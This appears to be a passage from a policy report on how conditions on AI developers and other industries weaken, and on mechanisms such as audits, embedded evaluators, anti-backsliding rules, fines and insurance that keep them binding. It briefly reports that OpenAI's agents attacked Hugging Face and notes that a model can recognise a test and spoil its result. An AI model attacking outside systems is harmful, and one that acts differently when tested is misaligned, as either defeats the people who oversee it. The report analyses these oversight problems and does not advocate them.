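Companies or their political allies lobbied over chips and machinery, and Boeing argued for its exemption from the rule on cockpit alerts. Lobbying is often how companies in a hurry put pressure on officials, so it isn't always a separate explanation from speed. But lobbying can't explain every case. Governments that borrowed from the World Bank had little political influence over it, and the Bank still paid them.

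Some conditions were badly designed from the start. Anthropic never clearly defined its level 4 safeguards, and the EU set a date for duties whose technical standards didn't exist yet. Failed World Bank programmes had about as many loan conditions as successful ones, so a long list of conditions doesn't seem to be bad design in itself. Bad design may itself result from haste, if people write rules before they know what is feasible.

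The most direct evidence that pressure for speed mattered comes from outside AI. Boeing's minutes link the description of MCAS to the cost of certification, and drug regulators approve more medicines in December. For AI, the evidence is mostly dates and public explanations by people who had reason to choose their words carefully. Pressure for speed probably contributed to the changes in developers' promises, but less to the H200 decision, where diplomacy and Nvidia's arguments seem to have mattered more.

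### The conditions nobody writes about

Broken promises usually get more news coverage than kept ones, so a collection of well-known cases will overstate how often conditions weaken. The EU's duties on general-purpose models became enforceable on schedule, and the FDA turned down a lymphoma drug because its confirmatory trials had enrolled too few patients. Neither event attracted as much attention as Anthropic's decision to abandon its promise to pause.

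METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a framework. The Future of Life Institute found that four of them had weakened or voided their pause promises. The other eight did not necessarily keep such a promise, since some may never have made one. A developer whose models are far from dangerous also has little reason to break its promise.

Complete counts are more reliable than single cases. Inspectors who checked every accelerated approval found that 13% had overdue trials, a lower share than the story of Makena might suggest, though they left out trials that had finished late. Counting can also reveal hidden weakening. Researchers who compared the World Bank's conditions with its payments, for example, found the conditions less strict than they looked.

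A further problem in comparing AI with other fields is that two possible causes occur together. Rost found that oversight was under more strain where AI was more capable, but the most capable systems also had the weakest institutions, so six cases couldn't show which caused the strain. AI developers are likewise under strong pressure for speed and write many of their own rules, and either could explain why their promises weakened.

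### Why some conditions held better than others

Officials can more easily justify early permission if they can take it back, as they can with accelerated drug approval. But the legal power to withdraw a drug is of limited use if withdrawal takes years and patients have no alternative. The FAA avoided this problem with Boeing by allowing small increases in production and keeping the power to refuse the next one. Nobody can undo a decision to export chips or publish model weights.

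Visible harm also makes a condition easier to defend. The FAA grounded the MAX fleet within three days of the second crash, while any harm from the FDA's review deadlines took years to detect. A job applicant rejected by faulty software may never find out. The EU postponed the duties that would protect such applicants, but not its ban on AI-generated intimate images, whose harm is easy to recognise.

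Governments and companies often tighten conditions after an accident or a scandal. Congress reformed aircraft certification after the two crashes, the Trump administration restricted remote access to chips after the scandal at Nvidia, and OpenAI paused training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's delay in November 2026 was unusual because no accident or scandal prompted it.

Missing information wasn't always what held these reforms back. Officials could have acted on remote access to chips at any time since 2023. Some reforms also lose support as the memory of an accident fades. Congress passed the rule on cockpit alerts in December 2020 and exempted the MAX 7 and MAX 10 from it two years later.

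## What keeps conditions binding

A condition that depends on people remembering an accident weakens as they forget it. Eight mechanisms can keep a condition in force longer, and they work best in combination. The limit on Boeing's production probably lasted because Boeing needed permission for every increase, the FAA had inspectors in the factories, and the officials who decided on increases earned nothing from faster deliveries.

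### Permission that comes late and runs out

Officials' inertia helps enforce a condition precedent, because the recipient gets no approval or money until they act. Lenders rely on this when they demand prior actions, and the FDA has relied on it since 2022 when it requires a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval. The condition fails if the recipient can undo the step once it has the money, or if officials accept something trivial in its place.

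Illinois has a condition precedent for AI, but it requires very little. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement mostly identifies the company and its contacts. The law's most demanding duty, a yearly audit, is not a condition for release. A stronger law would require the developer to include a satisfactory audit in its filing.

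A useful precondition for a release would be one that outsiders can check before launch. For instance, it might require that a named tester get 30 days with the finished model and its classifiers. The UK's AI Security Institute had only a short time with Fable 5.

If permission expires unless renewed, the same advantage lasts past the launch, because the holder has to keep asking. Under the US Clean Water Act, a permit to discharge waste into a river lasts at most five years. But if the holder applies for renewal on time and the agency is slow to decide, the old permit normally stays in force, so the delay benefits the holder. Officials will also hesitate to let permission lapse if millions of people use the product.

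If permission to run an AI model lapsed, the penalty could be milder than a shutdown. Suppose a developer had permission to run a model for six months and could renew it only if the model passed new tests against jailbreaks found since launch. If the permission lapsed, a weaker model could take over requests about cyberattacks and biology, as already happens with Fable 5, while everything else kept working. Leases on land for data centres could expire in the same way. Expiry doesn't work for published weights because nobody can take them back.

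Conditions are also harder to keep in place when they expire by default. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a draft federal bill under which developers would have to publish safety plans and undergo audits every six months. These duties would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them.

### A decider who does not answer for speed

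Aid officials are under pressure to spend their budgets before the financial year ends, which probably helps explain why the World Bank paid borrowers that had not reformed. The alternative is to give the decision to somebody whose pay and reputation don't depend on the date. At Boeing, some of the employees who represented the FAA while on the company's payroll kept important information from the agency. When the FAA's own officials controlled Boeing's production after 2024, they kept the production limit in place for almost 21 months. But those officials were also acting after two crashes and a blown-out door panel, so their independence may not fully explain the difference.

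Independence can fail because the company chooses and pays the supposedly independent person. Independence can also produce too much caution, because an official who is blamed for disasters but never for delays has a strong reason to keep asking for more evidence. Critics of the FDA made roughly this complaint before 1992.

Among the new arrangements for AI, a committee of directors comes closest to being an independent decision-maker. President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the work. Independent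 directors may well be more careful than the managers who run a launch, but they still answer to shareholders, who usually want the launch too.

A government body could decide instead. The draft federal bill would put oversight in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. That department also promotes American AI, and it had to balance promotion against oversight when it judged whether Fable 5 could return. A testing agency outside the department, whose budget did not depend on how many models it cleared, would be easier to trust.

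### Letting outsiders check

People can safely break a condition if nobody can find out. Local officials in Uganda did this with school grants until a survey exposed the losses. Three new arrangements bring outsiders into AI companies.

| | Illinois audits | METR inside Anthropic | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2028 | October 2026 | Auditors due by the end of 2026 |
| Who chooses the outsider | The developer | Anthropic | Each company |
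| What the outsider examines | Whether the developer follows its own framework, and its internal controls | Risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work |
| Who receives the findings | The public and the state, after the developer's redactions | The public, after narrow redactions | A committee of the company's board |
| Legal force | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | A private agreement | None, as the accord is voluntary |

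None of the three gives the outsider the power to stop a release.

Illinois was the first state to require such audits. They apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of these models and must explain every departure from the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The developer then has 30 days to publish the report.

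The developer may first black out whatever it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full report for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years. But DLA Piper notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to read the full version. An official who suspects that a developer has hidden a failure would need some other legal power to find out.

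The larger problem is that the developer writes the framework it is audited against, so it can get a good audit by writing an easy framework. Gallagher thinks Anthropic would probably pass an audit of the thin document it wrote for California's law, because Anthropic designed the document to be easy to satisfy. She compares this with accounting, where companies hire their own auditors but a separate non-profit board, supervised by a federal regulator, writes the standards. She also describes a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for the government to set the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

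The accord doesn't solve this problem. It names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so six companies could pass six different tests. In December the companies agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. Hiring the auditors first could help if they insist on better standards, but they may accept whatever their new clients propose.

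Embedded evaluators can see more than an auditor who visits once a year. Six METR employees have desks and company hardware at Anthropic, and roughly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may object to these redactions in public without revealing the redacted material. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, so the negotiations seem to have moved in the evaluators' favour.

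Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. Access comes in three levels, and evaluators at the lowest need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started at that level with one chapter of a risk report. Money is another difficulty. Anthropic is paying one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two already run a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer from within while doing other significant business with it.

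Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, while conceding that the parallel is imperfect. The important difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR. Doing so after so much publicity would be embarrassing, which gives the arrangement some protection.

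### Weakening a condition in public

The Illinois law and SB 53 both require covered developers to publish any material change to their frameworks, with a justification, within 30 days. Critics, customers and legislators can then respond, much as the EU's published drafts let people see how the high-risk duties had changed. Whoever weakens a condition also has to find a reason that can withstand public scrutiny.

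Under these state laws, however, developers can justify a change after making it, and nobody has to accept the justification. A developer could say only that competitors are ahead. Zhu's comparison of frameworks also suggests that developers' accounts of their changes omit a lot. A better rule would require developers to provide the old and new wording side by side, with evidence supporting each change that weakens a condition, at least 30 days before the changes take effect.

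The US Clean Water Act goes further, with a rule against backsliding. A discharge permit limits how much of each pollutant a factory or sewage works may release. Since 1987, section 402(o) of the Act has broadly forbidden regulators to renew, reissue or change a permit with looser limits than the old one had. The main exceptions are:

- the plant has changed substantially
- new information, other than a revised regulation or test method, would have justified a looser limit in the first place
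- the regulator made a technical mistake or misread the law when it set certain kinds of limit
- events outside the holder's control make a looser limit necessary, and no reasonable remedy is available
- the holder installed the required treatment equipment, ran it properly and still could not meet the limit

Even when an exception applies, the new limit can't be looser than the national standards for that kind of discharge or cause the river to fail its water quality standard.

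There is little direct evidence of how much pollution this rule has prevented. It applies nationwide, so there is no obvious comparison group of similar plants without it, and American rivers were already getting cleaner for other reasons, including public spending on sewage treatment. The rule may also discourage some progress. A plant that cleans its water better than its permit requires has good reason to keep the regulator from writing that performance into the next permit, because the plant could never go back to the looser limit.

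Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite is a good test of how such a rule would work for AI. The company had learned that its methods could not predict danger with the sixfold margin its first policy required. That looks like new information and would probably justify changing the testing rule. The conduct of rivals is harder to classify. The Clean Water Act has no exception for a factory whose competitor pollutes more, but an AI developer would surely argue that a rival's progress is an event outside its control. Anyone drafting an AI version should specify in the text whether it counts as one.

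Regulators also need limits they can compare. A limit of 20 milligrams per litre is clearly looser than one of 10, but it is much harder to tell whether "substantially accelerating from historical rates" is looser than the version with a number. A developer that can never withdraw a promise will make fewer promises, just as SB 53 gives developers a reason to put little in the frameworks it requires. A legal minimum would help, as would letting developers label a new commitment as a trial with an end date, since Karnofsky reasonably argues that they need room to experiment.

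### What a breach costs

A company deciding whether to break a condition can compare two amounts. The condition holds if

p × F + L > V,

where p is the chance that someone detects and punishes the breach, F is the penalty, L is the other losses the company expects, such as customers who leave, and V is the value of the time it saves. (This treats the company as purely calculating. Plenty of people keep promises they could profitably break.)

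SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In May 2026 Anthropic stated a revenue run rate of $47 billion a year, at which it would take about 11 minutes to bring in that amount. The AI Act's fine for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, which at the same run rate would be $1.41 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. For a fast-growing company the actual maximum would be lower, because the EU would base the fine on the previous year's turnover, while a run rate projects a short recent period over a whole year.

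If breaking a rule let a company of this size release a model 30 days early, and the model added 5% to its revenue, the time saved would be worth about $193 million, ignoring costs. Under SB 53's penalty for one violation, deterring the company would take another $192 million in expected losses, even if detection were certain. The full European fine would be enough to deter it without other losses if the chance of detection were 14%. But if the Commission usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, the fine would be $141 million, which alone would not deter the company even if detection were certain.

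Newer American proposals do little to change this. Illinois can demand $3 million for a repeat violation, which is about 34 minutes of revenue. The draft federal bill would allow up to $1 million per violation per day. A daily penalty is sensible because the gain from a breach also grows daily, but a 30-day violation would still cost at most $30 million.

Losing permission to offer a model may hurt a company more than any other penalty. Anthropic had to switch off its two newest models in June 2026, and Fable 5 stayed off for 18 days, which probably worried the company far more than any fine under SB 53 would have. A penalty can also be too large to be credible. If a fine would bankrupt a company that hospitals and ministries depend on, officials will hesitate to impose it, and the chance of punishment falls towards zero. Officials therefore deter more with a moderate penalty they reliably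 collect than with a ruinous one everyone expects them to waive.

### Making developers buy insurance

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can cause more harm than it can pay for. Fines and lawsuits don't deter such a company from causing harm beyond that limit. A firm with $100 billion in assets loses the same $100 billion whether it causes $200 billion or $2 trillion in damage, so liability gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster.

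Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, asks whether compulsory insurance could fill this gap. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has reasons to prevent them. It can charge careless customers more, inspect them, refuse to cover them, or make cover depend on safety practices. But insurance also creates moral hazard, because a company takes less care when someone else pays for its accidents. Insurance therefore reduces harm only if the insurer's pressure outweighs this effect. Trout collects cases of both outcomes. Some insurers enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, while others charged too little to win customers or encouraged box-ticking.

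He expects little from a broad requirement to buy ordinary insurance and prefers a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes, which standard policies typically exclude. One specialised insurer would cover the few leading developers, ideally as a mutual, which its customers own. The law would forbid a developer to use an insurer it owns alone. A single insurer would have no rival to undercut, and developers who share one another's losses would have a reason to object when one of them is reckless.

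Compulsory insurance for frontier developers, through an insurer they own, is still a proposal. It is attractive because proof of cover could be required before release, and the insurer would lose money if it misjudged the risk. But the developers who own the insurer may all want to move fast, and a catastrophe that has never happened is very hard to price. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the conclusion, although he states that the company did not fund the research.

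### Conditions built into the machine

Technical enforcement works without an official having to act. Fable 5's classifiers divert a dangerous request even if nobody at Anthropic is watching, and Nvidia's location checks can show that a chip has left Malaysia. In both cases the condition applies continuously and costs little to enforce once the system is built.

The owner of a system can usually change its technical checks, as Anthropic can with its classifiers. A check also covers only what it measures, so a location check does not detect whether hardware is being rented remotely. Someone with plenty of time and the hardware in their own building may find a way around the check.

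Dividing control would help keep conditions binding. A developer could encrypt a finished model's weights and give an outside tester one of the two keys needed to unlock them, so that neither could start a public release alone. A chip could need a new digital licence every few months to keep running at full speed, which would combine technical enforcement with expiry. But if the body that issues the licences suffers a cyberattack, or a government withholds them in a trade dispute, data centres that broke no rule could be shut down.

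### Binding rivals together

The other mechanisms mostly make the consequences of a breach worse, while binding all rivals at once reduces the gain from it. In the example above, releasing 30 days early was worth $193 million. If three-quarters of that came from customers who would otherwise have gone to a rival, making the rival wait too would cut the gain to about $48 million. The EU's duties on general-purpose models reduce the gain in this way because they apply to every provider that sells in Europe, wherever it trains its models.

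Developers could try to bind one another by agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists several ways for them to cooperate, from testing each other's models to a joint promise to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. The obstacle is antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to hold back output, and a joint pause may look like such an agreement. Felstead argues that the risk of a lawsuit can deter developers even when a court might side with them. He proposes clearer guidance from regulators and legislation modelled on existing protections for joint research and information sharing.

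Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring. The White House accord may raise the same concern, because the companies are to meet regularly under it to set standards. The danger is real, since six leading firms that agree on a comfortable pace could also be protecting their prices.

A law that binds everyone avoids this problem. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, grew out of the draft federal bill. It would require companies training the largest models to publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

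A common rule can also lower the standard for everybody. As introduced, the bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. In November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would make the federal rules a minimum and let more protective state laws survive, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. Under a federal maximum, companies could weaken the condition everywhere by winning one argument in Washington, whereas a minimum would let Illinois keep its audits however weak the federal standard is.

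No American law binds a developer that trains and sells only in China. People will therefore still be able to cite "China won't stop" as a reason to loosen conditions, and sometimes it will be a good reason.

### The cost of binding too tightly

A condition that nobody can weaken will eventually be wrong. For example, the Illinois law's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations could become both too weak and too strict. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today will need about a ninth as many in two years. An equally capable model would then fall outside the law, at least if its developer had not trained anything larger. The law would still cover larger models, which might by then be ordinary and harmless.

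Strict conditions can also protect the companies that are already ahead. A $5 million audit would cost 1% of revenue for a developer that has just reached $500 million, but only about 0.01% for one with $47 billion. Illinois reduces this disparity by exempting smaller developers from the audit and dividing its administrative fees proportionally among the large ones. However, a developer that crosses the threshold after 2027 still faces the full audit requirement within 90 days.

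Companies may also leave states with strict rules. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports a warning from Matt Schruers, who leads the technology trade group CCIA, that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most and could drive some services out of the strictest states. CCIA's chief economist has estimated that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, so it is better evidence of the industry's position than of the cost of state laws.

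How easily a company can avoid a condition by leaving depends on what the condition applies to. A company can move a planned data centre to another country before construction starts, but it is harder to give up several hundred million European customers. Conditions on selling a product should therefore hold better than conditions on building or training it in a particular place. However, sales conditions apply later, when a dangerous model may already exist.

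### What a written criterion can fix

A lifting criterion addresses the first of these problems, a condition that stays in force after the reason for it is gone. People can reasonably make a condition strict if they have agreed what will end it. They can also defend it better, because a company that wants it lifted has to produce the evidence the criterion requires instead of complaining about the delay.

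For a model with strong cyber capabilities, the criterion could be that only vetted users get the full functions until two outside teams, with 500 hours each, have failed to find a universal jailbreak. A government tester would decide whether they had failed. If the tester reached no decision within 90 days, the restriction would continue for another 90 days and the tester would publish the reason. The 500-hour figure is arbitrary, and developers would first have to finish agreeing on what "universal jailbreak" means. But customers could make plans based on such a rule, and outsiders could see whether anyone had broken it.

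The default in that example favours caution. The opposite default, which ends the restriction on day 90 unless the tester objects, would suit a case where delay itself causes deaths. Either is better than leaving the default unstated, because the side that benefits from confusion will then supply its own default.

A criterion does much less to reduce the advantage of incumbents or to prevent relocation. A new company at least knows what it must achieve, but it still has to pay for the tests, and a developer can move to avoid a criterion as easily as to avoid a condition. A criterion also cannot correct a bad measurement, such as a result from a test that the model recognised as a test. The text should therefore also state what would bring the restriction back, such as an attack that the tests missed, and who may reimpose it without waiting for a hearing.
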